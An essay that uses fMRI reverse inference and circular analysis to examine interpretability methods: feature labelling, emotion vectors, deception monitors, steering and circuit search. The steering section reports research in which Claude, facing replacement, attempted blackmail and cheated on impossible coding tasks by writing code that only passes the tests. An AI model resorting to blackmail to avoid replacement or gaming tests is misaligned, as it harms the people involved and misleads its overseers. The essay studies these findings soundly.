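The Bayes factor measures selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when the process is present than when it is absent. If a region is active in half of all tasks whether or not they involve the process, the factor is 1 and activity there is not evidence of the process.

Poldrack estimated the factor for the popular inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means someone is using language. He counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons then in the BrainMap database, drawn from 749 papers, had reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that area.

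| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If the prior probability of language was 0.5, activity in the region raises the odds from 1:1 to 2.3:1, a probability of 0.69. If the prior was only 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.3:9, a probability of about 0.20. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

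The lower prior is often more realistic. Researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task was not designed to involve, because they don't need a scan to know that people reading aloud are using language. Inactivity in the region is even less informative than activity. Most of the language comparisons in the table showed no activity there, so on the same figures inactivity lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

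The result also depends on the size of the region. When Poldrack repeated the search at the same spot, a 4-millimetre cube gave a Bayes factor of 4.5 and a 40-millimetre cube gave 1.7. A larger block includes more tissue that does other things. One standard atlas region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so the factor for a claim about "Broca's area" as a whole is probably nearer 2 than 4.

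### What are the mental processes?

Another weakness of the table is that "language" is a very broad category. BrainMap divided it into speech, syntax, meaning, the sounds of words and their spelling, and divided memory into little more than explicit, implicit and working memory. Psychologists draw much finer distinctions in their theories. Poldrack considered the coarseness of these categories the most important limitation of his analysis, because nobody can estimate how selectively a region responds to a process without an agreed list of processes and the tasks that involve them.

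Ten years later, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, compared their field unfavourably with molecular biology, where a researcher can give a protein's accession number and be sure that everyone means the same protein. They found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Researchers who use the phrase are adopting a theory, which may be wrong, that the task isolates one process called working memory. In 99 abstracts, the phrase referred to the N-back task, in which people compare each item with one they saw a few steps earlier. Other researchers had seriously questioned whether that task measures working memory.

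Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of concepts to look for either. They can search a network for one direction that matches "deception", or for a separate direction for each of several kinds of deception, and they will probably find something in either case. But a network trained to predict text may not divide deception into the same categories that English words do.

### Three defences

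Poldrack's original paper pointed out that reverse inference can help scientists discover things even though it is invalid as a deduction. In the blog post *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which peer reviewers had begun to use.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish weak from strong reverse inference in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. In weak reverse inference, a researcher sees activity in the striatum and gets the idea that punishment might be rewarding, which another experiment then tests. In strong reverse inference, the researcher accepts that punishment is rewarding because of the activity itself. The two can be hard to separate in practice, since researchers usually test ideas they already find fairly plausible. But much of the trouble comes from researchers who make only the weak inference and report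 it as the strong one.

A second defence comes from Florian Hutzler, who calculated the strength of reverse inference within one known task. Suppose people are reading, and the only question is whether they are working out a word's spelling or its meaning. A region that responds to dozens of other things may distinguish those two quite well, because the person in the scanner is not doing the other things. Poldrack accepted the analysis but thought it proved his point, because researchers rarely have data from very similar tasks and mostly turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect.

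The third option is to reverse the inference and ask which of two theories better predicts the pattern of brain activity, as Henson (2006) does in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*. Some psychologists think that recognising a word from an earlier list depends only on how strong the memory is. Others think that recalling the moment one saw the word is a different process from feeling that it is familiar. Henson's team found that one region was more active when people said they remembered a word, and another when they said they just knew it. Two processes explain this more easily than one does, even if those regions also do other things.

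Forward inference has limits too, because it can show that one theory does better than another without ruling out a third that does just as well. The second region, for example, might have been active because people were double-checking an uncertain answer. Henson's team tested this with another experiment in which people rated their confidence, and the region responded to low confidence whether the word was old or new. The data then also fitted a revised single-strength theory.

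### Larger databases and mind-reading classifiers

Combining thousands of studies may show whether a brain region is selective, even though one study cannot. Tal Yarkoni and colleagues built Neurosynth, a database that automatically extracts brain coordinates and psychological terms from published papers. According to Poldrack and Yarkoni, it held over 10,000 studies and 360,000 points of activity by 2016. The automation is crude, and the software cannot reliably distinguish increases in activity from decreases. But errors in individual papers matter less in a collection this large, and researchers can use it to estimate the probability of a mental process given activity, as well as the probability of activity given a mental process.

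How often a task activates a brain region can be very different from how well activity in that region indicates the task. Researchers have linked the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, to pain, empathy, attention, errors, the sounds of words and much else. Luke Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to show that nearly every kind of task tends to activate it. They also found that its activity best indicates a narrower set of processes, switching between tasks and holding back a response. Its activity during pain may therefore reflect something that most demanding tasks have in common.

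A large database does not end the arguments. When two neuroscientists used Neurosynth in 2015 to argue that part of the cingulate cortex is selective for pain, Yarkoni, one of Neurosynth's creators, replied with a post whose title begins *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. He does think such databases help at least somewhat, because without them researchers infer people's mental states from a handful of earlier studies and very rarely give any numbers.

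The other approach is decoding, in which software learns to recognise patterns across the whole brain. Poldrack and colleagues trained a classifier on some people's scans and used it to identify which of eight tasks other people were doing, with over 80% accuracy. A later classifier chose among 26 task comparisons and was right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had learned something about the tasks and not just the quirks of each experiment. In 2013, Koyejo and Poldrack predicted the mental processes that a task was thought to involve, with fairly high accuracy for many of them.

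But all these classifiers chose from a list of possible answers. A classifier whose only options are "face" and "house" must pick one of them even when someone is thinking about something else. Poldrack and Yarkoni wrote in 2016 that decoding mental states without such constraints was still closer to fiction than to science. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, a later attempt at large-scale decoding, expresses only a "hope" that decoding can put reverse inference on a firm footing.

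Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which treats brain activity as a sign of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, which treats it as the mechanism that carries the process out. A doctor can use a marker in the blood to diagnose a disease that the marker does not cause. Similarly, a classifier can predict a mental process equally well whether the brain activity it uses causes the process, results from it, or merely accompanies it. In one study Weiskopf cites, researchers could decode the processing of rewards and penalties from 30% of all voxels, in virtually every major part of the brain, but it would be odd to conclude that almost a third of the brain exists to process them.

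A court or a doctor may want only a good predictor, but a simpler form of the old problem still applies. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* uses anxiety as an example. If researchers find a brain pattern in people who report feeling anxious, they can use it to identify anxiety in someone else only if other mental states don't also produce that pattern.

### How a feature gets its name

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's features based on the passages where they are most active. This corresponds to the second step of Poldrack's argument, with the feature being active when the text is about X. The third step corresponds to later seeing the feature active and concluding that the model is engaged in X.

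A feature's label can be accurate for the passages that inspired it and poor for the rest, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a feature's 20 strongest passages, out of a million, all describe someone telling a lie, so a researcher labels it "deception". The feature is active to some degree on 10,000 passages, but only 1,000 of these are about lying. The others are about poker, stage magic, surprise parties and camouflage. The feature is also inactive on 4,000 passages about lying. The label is therefore right for every passage the researcher read, but it is wrong for 90% of the passages on which the feature is active, and the feature misses 80% of the passages about lying. To find both errors, the researcher would need to sample passages from the feature's whole range of activity and, separately, passages about lying.

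Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in 2021 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme in one collection and a different theme in another. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

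More recent work has not solved the problem of inferring what a model is thinking from its active features. Researchers can check whether a label predicts where a feature will be active, but when Heap and colleagues ran such a test, labels for a random network's features could score about as well as labels for a trained network's features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also note that a network's activations can be broken down into features in more than one way, so another dictionary of features may divide "deception" differently or not contain it.

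The alternative is to start with a name and look for a direction that matches it. This avoids guessing what a feature means from a few examples, but the result depends on the texts used to define the name.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most thorough recent example is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The result was a direction for each emotion, which they call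 an emotion vector.

The researchers then tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents. The passages on which each vector was most active illustrated the right emotion. In another test, they kept the wording almost constant and changed a number. When a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers, although the user claimed to feel great. A vector that responded only to frightening words would have been equally active at both doses.

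So the labels have real support, but they don't show whose emotion the activity represents. The user in this example is cheerful, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as reflecting the danger of the situation. The same vectors are active for the emotions of users, fictional characters and Claude's own "Assistant" character. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. Their activity at the end of a user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before Claude's reply (a correlation of 0.11). Anyone who saw the "desperate" vector active in a transcript would first need to check whether Claude was reading about someone else's desperation, such as that of a person facing eviction.

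Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something closer to a lasting mood. They created dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else, and trained a probe to pick the right emotion from 15. On dialogues it had not seen, the probe was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues, which testing on unseen examples from the same source had not revealed.

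They call their main finding "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and stress that these do not imply any feeling. An outside philosophical paper, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similarly argues that the evidence supports the presence of emotion concepts but not of complete artificial emotions.

To test how much of this evidence could come from vocabulary alone, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the decoding part of the study using static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which discards their order, and used the averages in place of a language model's activations. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that another researcher had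 generated with the same instructions, covering 12 emotions.

The word averages identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. A story written without the word "grief" can still mention funerals, tears and empty chairs. Even a direction made from the emotion word alone was right about 30% of the time. Decoding an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of emotion richer than word association.

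This criticism is limited. Barenholtz tested the method, not Claude, and he acknowledges that averaged word vectors cannot address the Tylenol prompts or the experiments in which researchers changed the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word vectors to reproduce some of the structure they found, such as the grouping of similar emotions.

Barenholtz also discusses a study of "pain" directions in 25 open models, which shows how easily a choice of method can make a direction look selective. Tagliabue and colleagues computed their direction by subtracting the average for various control sentences, some of them about fear, from the average for sentences about pain. Its overlap with fear was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. But subtracting the fear sentences had removed much of what pain and fear share. In a second version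 of their paper, the researchers measured both directions against a neutral baseline, and the overlap rose to 0.58, while the overlap with negative emotion in general rose from 0.21 to 0.77. An active "pain" direction is therefore much less specific to pain than it first appeared.

### Rare events and false alarms

A very selective feature can still be a poor guide when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer has a "deception" feature that is active on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones. The Bayes factor is 90/5, or 18, far better than the 2.3 for Broca's area and well into the "strong" range. The developer checks 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive:

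| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real, so an investigator who opened flagged transcripts at random would read more than fifty, on average, for each real case.

The same feature would look much more reliable in a laboratory test. Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples, because that makes efficient use of the data. With 1,000 of each, the feature would be active on 900 deceptive transcripts and 50 honest ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be real. Only the prior has changed. Hutzler's defence of reverse inference works for the same reason, because knowing the task rules out most of the alternatives in advance.

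For half of the alarms to be correct in the 1-in-1,000 case, the developer would need a Bayes factor of 999. If the feature still caught 90% of deceptive transcripts, it could be active on no more than about 0.09% of honest ones. Adding a second detector would help if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. If each had a factor of 18, their combined factor would be 324, and about a quarter of the transcripts that both flagged would be deceptive. In practice, two features that both respond to spy novels will make the same mistakes.

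The feature could still be useful for screening. It reduces 100,000 transcripts to about 5,000 and misses only 10 of the 100 deceptive ones, which could save a lot of work if there is an easy second check. But it would be a bad basis for accusing a model of lying or for clearing one. The calculation also assumes that laboratory error rates hold in ordinary use. The emotion vectors are active for fictional characters as well as for the Assistant. If a deception feature behaves similarly, more requests for crime stories would produce more false alarms.

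### What does steering prove?

Interpretability researchers have a good reply to much of this criticism because they can change a network and see what happens, whereas fMRI researchers mostly observe the brain. If strengthening a "desperate" vector makes a model act desperately, the vector evidently affects the model's behavior and doesn't just correlate with it.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in a scenario where Claude, working as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude tried blackmail in 72% of trials when they added a small amount of the "desperate" vector to its activations, and in 66% when they subtracted the "calm" vector. It never did when they subtracted the same amount of "desperate" or added "calm".

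They found a similar effect on programming tasks designed to be impossible, where a model can either admit failure or cheat by writing code that only passes the tests. Across seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning. A monitor that read only the text would have missed the influence, which is an argument for examining the model's internal activity.

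These experiments show that the vector affects the output and is not merely a correlate. They also count against the explanation that any disturbance of the activations produces bad behaviour, because adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The "sad" result also allows a sort of forward inference, in Henson's sense, against the theory that negative emotions in general lead to blackmail, since that theory predicts that adding "sad" would increase it.

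But steering does not solve the problem of selectivity. It shows what tends to happen when someone activates a vector, whereas a person monitoring a model wants to know what is happening when the vector is already active. The "desperate" vector can cause blackmail and still be poor evidence of it, because the vector is also active when a user writes about unemployment and eviction, where no blackmail follows. Blackmail can also have other causes. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made it more common too, and the transcripts then read as confident and untroubled, so an alarm based on "desperate" might well miss those cases. Proving that the deception feature causes deception would not reduce the number of false alarms in the invented example.

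A change in behaviour also does not establish what the vector does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the component's function. The "desperate" vector might represent an emotion, urgency, high stakes, or the sort of story in which characters take drastic action, any of which could lead to more blackmail. Testing a vector at only one strength can also mislead. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, apparently because it disrupted Claude's planning and Claude simply told the whole company about the affair. The experiments with "desperate" and "calm" may also be less independent than they look, since adding the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely.

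Neuroscientists have long faced this problem because, although fMRI cannot intervene in the brain, other methods can. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, but the birds recover after researchers permanently destroy the same region. The region therefore cannot be essential to singing, and suddenly silencing it apparently disrupted other regions that depended on it. Hu and colleagues describe the reverse in language models, where later components partly compensate after researchers disable an attention head, one of the units that move information between words. A steering result likewise reflects both the vector and how the rest of the network reacts to an unusual input.

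A further objection is that an intervention can work by activating a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda made this argument in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, about patching, the swapping of activations between inputs. The essential point needs only two numbers. Suppose that the first number, a, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, but no later layer uses it. The second, b, strongly affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary use:

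- true statement: (a, b) = (1, 0)
- false statement: (a, b) = (−1, 0)

A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, which is half a and half b, by moving the false statement along it until its position on the diagonal matches that of the true one. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, even though b never carried the information about whether the statement was true. That information was in a, which has no effect on the output. Because the diagonal combines the two, patching it makes it look like the direction the network uses to represent truth.

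Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can count as "illusions" under this definition, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they had trained and evaluated their patches. Wu's group also agreed that the examples had been good for the field.

The objection applies most strongly when software searches for whichever direction has the biggest effect, because the search may well find a diagonal like this one. Sofroniew and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting averages. In the two-number example, subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives (2, 0), which has no b component. Their method is therefore less prone to this error, but any average over stories about desperate people will also include whatever else those stories have in common.

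A better test of causal role would start with a specific claim about what the vector does and derive predictions that other accounts do not make. Hu and colleagues suggest specifying where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. For example, if "desperate" represents urgency, it should have about as much effect in a harmless task with a tight deadline as under a threat of deletion. If it represents a threat to the Assistant, it should be much less active in the deadline task, and subtracting it in that task should make little difference.

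## Would different analysts reach the same conclusion from the same data?

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, reports the best-known test of whether different teams reach the same conclusions from the same brain scans. The researchers scanned 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles that could win or lose them money, and gave the scans to 70 teams, 69 of which had published fMRI research. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, each about how activity in a particular brain region relates to a feature of the gambles, such as the size of the possible gain.

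The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data as they normally would, answer yes or no to each hypothesis, and hand in their methods and brain maps. They had to correct for testing the whole brain, but could choose how.

No two teams used the same workflow. On one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams answered yes, and on three others only 5.7% did. On the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% answered yes. Across all nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with about 50% if they had answered by coin toss. Two teams picked at random would disagree with each other more often than that average suggests. On the most contested hypothesis, they would give different answers nearly half the time (2 × 0.371 × 0.629 ≈ 0.47).

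For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams found a significant result. A researcher who wanted a positive result for any of the hypotheses could therefore have got one by choosing among workflows that laboratories use. Statisticians call the defensible choices that can change an analysis's result **researcher degrees of freedom**.

### Why the teams disagreed

The teams' maps agreed more before thresholding than after. Before thresholding, the average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis. Within the largest group of similar maps, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.85. After thresholding, some teams' maps had no active voxels and others had tens of thousands. Among voxels that any team marked as active, the typical similarity between two teams' maps was at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

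A threshold can turn a small difference between teams into opposite answers. If the cut-off is 3.1, a team whose test statistic is 3.2 answers yes and a team that gets 3.0 answers no. But thresholds were only part of the problem, because the answers varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and anatomical boundaries to every team's maps.

Earlier steps in the workflow must have mattered too. Teams with smoother maps were more likely to report significant results. Most teams blur their data on purpose, but the amount of blurring they applied did not by itself predict a positive answer, so the difference seems to have come from other steps, such as how a team allowed for head movements. The choice of software and correction method may also have mattered, though the evidence for that was weaker.

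Some of the variation came from mistakes. On two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern from most of the others. Four of the seven had failed to separate the brain's response to larger gains from its general response to doing the task.

A meta-analysis of the teams' maps supported four of the nine hypotheses, and most teams had answered no to three of those four. The majority was a poor guide here because a team that finds nothing significant may have used a less sensitive method. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops further ways to combine many analyses of one dataset and applies them to 55 of the teams' maps. These methods assume that every workflow is correct, which is hard to accept without checking, given the seven reversed maps.

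Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would answer yes to each of the nine hypotheses. The true share averaged 28%, but researchers outside the teams predicted 69% on average, and team members predicted 60%. Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly but still expected far too many positive results. They tended to bet in line with their own team's answers, so they may have assumed that other teams would find what theirs had.

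### Does yes-or-no scoring exaggerate the disagreement?

*The Failure of Blobology*, a 2022 commentary on fMRI, points out that asking for a yes-or-no answer itself creates some of the disagreement. The example of 3.2 and 3.0 shows this, and the meta-analysis also suggests that the teams agreed more than their answers indicate. But the question format doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because unthresholded maps of the same scans still had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.52.

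The study probably understates the problem in another respect, because the teams had no particular reason to prefer a yes. Scientists choosing how to analyze data for their own paper usually know which result they want to publish.

Later studies of the same design have had mixed results. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) compared 38 analyses of data from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of the analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. That was more agreement than the fMRI teams reached on most of their hypotheses, but the fNIRS analyses agreed less on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in earlier research.

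The spread was much wider in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), a social science study in which 71 teams tested one hypothesis on the same data. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Differences in thresholds cannot explain these opposite results. In 89 written conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times, and judged that the data could not test it 12 times. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained which conclusions they reached.

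### Choosing voxels by the result

The fMRI teams had their hypotheses before they saw the data. Researchers can distort their findings more when they use the result to choose which data to report. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with a suspicion that some published correlations were too good to be true. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at being rejected in a game. Another reported 0.96 between brain activity and proneness to anxiety. Errors of measurement limit how high a correlation can be expected to go:

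r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and colleagues estimated that the reliability of fMRI measures rarely exceeds 0.7. So even if a trait and a region's activity were perfectly correlated, a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.75, which is √(0.8 × 0.7).

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the correlations in 55 papers. Researchers replied about 53 of the papers. In 28 of those, they had correlated a trait with activity in each voxel, kept only the voxels where the correlation was high, and then reported the correlation in those voxels.

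Suppose a researcher scans ten people and measures 10,000 voxels, none of which has anything to do with the trait being studied. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.72 or higher to pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01, and about 100 voxels will pass by chance. Averaging their activity raises the correlation further, because it cancels out much of the noise unrelated to the trait. When Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of this size using pure noise, they got very high correlations and convincing scatterplots.

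They also gave an example from the stock market. They compared 3,315 shares with temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten days of trading, and kept only the shares that correlated strongly. The selected shares had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures.

Circular analysis can create an apparent difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). The researchers had picked that spot because of its correlation in men, so only the figure for men was inflated. They picked another region because of its correlation in women, and the pattern there was reversed. Picking regions this way would probably produce the same reversal in random numbers.

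Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this. It can make it likely that a selected region responds to something, but chance still affects which voxels are selected, and therefore the measured size of the response. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a properly corrected threshold, and then tested A against B on the same data. Although A and B did not truly differ, 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference, at a threshold that should have produced about five.

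### How large was the inflation?

When Vul and colleagues replied to their critics, they knew of just one reanalysis that measured the inflation directly. Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford took a correlation of about 0.81 and recalculated it, using separate data to choose the voxels and to measure the effect. The correlation fell to about 0.56, which cut the variance explained (the square of the correlation) from 66% to 31%. The inflation will vary between studies with the number of people, the number of voxels, the threshold and the size of the true effect.

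Critics mostly accepted that the numbers were inflated but disputed how much it mattered. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Matthew Lieberman, Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager argued that searching the whole brain for correlated voxels is a valid single step. They said the correlation reported afterwards only describes the voxels that passed, and that nobody used it to estimate the strength of the relationship. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, Vul and colleagues quoted a paper Lieberman had co-written that seems to use such a correlation as an estimate. It concluded from the correlation that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variance as a personality questionnaire did (74% against 16%).

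Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 18 people instead of ten, the correlation needed to pass p < 0.01 falls from about 0.72 to about 0.54, so a voxel that passes by chance tends to show a smaller correlation. The two explanations are compatible. In Vul and colleagues' survey, the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 or higher had 12 people on average, and none had more than 16.

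Nichols and Poline's 2009 *Commentary on Vul et al.* called Vul's argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate results. A year later, Nichols, Vul, Kriegeskorte, Poldrack and a fifth researcher set out their remaining differences in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. Nichols thought circularity produced few false positives but many exaggerated effects. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained slight distortions and that few results were pure noise. Poldrack expected the worst errors where researchers combined circular analysis with an uncorrected threshold.

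A demonstration by Kriegeskorte and Simmons's group fits that last suggestion. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions at an uncorrected threshold. They then split the data in half to train and test a decoder. It identified both the type of object and the judging task with over 90% accuracy, and did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, and the decoder could no longer identify the task.

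The group also examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). It did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the number distorted by the circular analysis.

### Choosing features by the result

An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by searching for a component and then evaluating it on the examples used in the search. Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and a million features that have nothing to do with deception, so each classifies transcripts no better than a coin toss. The best of the million will probably still classify 73 or 74 of the transcripts correctly. If the researcher calls it a "deception feature" and reports 74% accuracy, a colleague who tries it on new transcripts will get about 50%. Real features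 overlap, and many are inactive on any given text, so luck alone would produce a lower top score, but that score would still overstate the feature's accuracy.

Steering gives researchers similar opportunities. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of impossible tasks and a steering vector makes no difference. A researcher tries 20 strengths, with 50 runs at each. The highest of the 20 cheating rates will be about 42% on average, and a paper that showed only that strength would seem to report a real effect. Real effects can also depend on the strength, as with the "angry" vector. A graph of every strength tried lets readers judge whether an effect is real. Researchers may also choose which transcripts to print, and three striking ones out of 50 are weak evidence of what happened in the other 47.

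The remedy in both fields is to use one part of the data to choose the voxel, feature or strength and another part to measure the effect. This is a bigger sacrifice in brain imaging, where scanning time is expensive, than in interpretability, where researchers can usually write more prompts.

But new prompts are not always different enough. The five neuroscientists discussed whether independent data must come from different people, and several said it depends on the claim. New scans of the same people can support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general needs new people. By the same reasoning, new prompts from an old template support only a claim about that template. Sofroniew and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved their probe for hidden emotions from artificial dialogues to ordinary documents.

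### Choices in the search for a circuit

Interpretability researchers also have to make many choices before they have any result to be tempted by. These are some of the main ones:

| Choice | Typical options | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Early, middle or late | A probe may find a concept in one layer and not in another |
| Dictionary size | Thousands to millions of features | A larger dictionary may split one feature into several |
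| Ablation type (how to disable a component) | Set it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt | Each removes different information, and zero may be a value the network never meets in normal use |
| Prompt set | Templates, paraphrases or ordinary text | A component may matter only for some wordings |
| Metric | Probability of the right answer, or its lead over a wrong one | A component that boosts both answers equally may change the probability and not the lead |
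| Threshold | Keep the top 1% of connections, or the top 5% | A slightly different score can put a connection in or out of the circuit |

Three options for each of the six would already allow 3⁶, or 729, different analyses.

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024) that some of these choices change the results of patching (swapping activations between inputs). They compared different metrics and ways of altering the prompt, such as adding random noise to a word or replacing it with a similar one, and found that these choices could change which parts of the network a researcher identified as important.

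Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extended this to whole circuits. Researchers usually decide which connections belong in a circuit by giving each one an importance score. They run the model on a prompt x, then run it again with a single connection carrying the value it would have on an altered prompt. The score is the change in the output:

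S = Y(x, connection as on altered prompt) − Y(x, connection as on x)

They average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Computing the scores exactly takes two runs for each connection on each prompt, so 30,000 connections and 1,000 prompts would require 60 million runs. Most researchers therefore use quick approximations based on gradients.

Méloux and colleagues tested three standard tasks on GPT-2 small and on two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights. In one task, the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. They repeated the search for a circuit on 100 random resamples of the prompts, on paraphrased prompts, with stronger and weaker changes to the input, and with different methods of averaging and approximation. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number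 that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or about 0.33.

The circuits differed under nearly every kind of variation. When the researchers changed several settings at once on the year-prediction task, they got many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the rest. The importance score of a given connection varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, even before they applied any threshold. This was true even when they calculated the scores exactly, which was practical for only one task on GPT-2 small. Approximating the scores added more noise.

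Some of that variation may reflect real differences in how the network handles different prompts. If a network relies on one connection for short sentences and another for long ones, both connections will have unstable scores. A single circuit drawn from the averages would mislead people if it were presented as the mechanism for every sentence. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes. Readers would then know whether a connection appeared in 98 of 100 searches or in 55. Their experiments cover fairly small models and much-studied tasks, so circuits in the largest models could be more stable or less stable.

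### When several circuits fit equally well

Better statistics will not settle every disagreement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by testing that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by testing for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combining the results.

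The researchers found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both got a perfect score on the standard causal test in more than one place. This is **non-identifiability**, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

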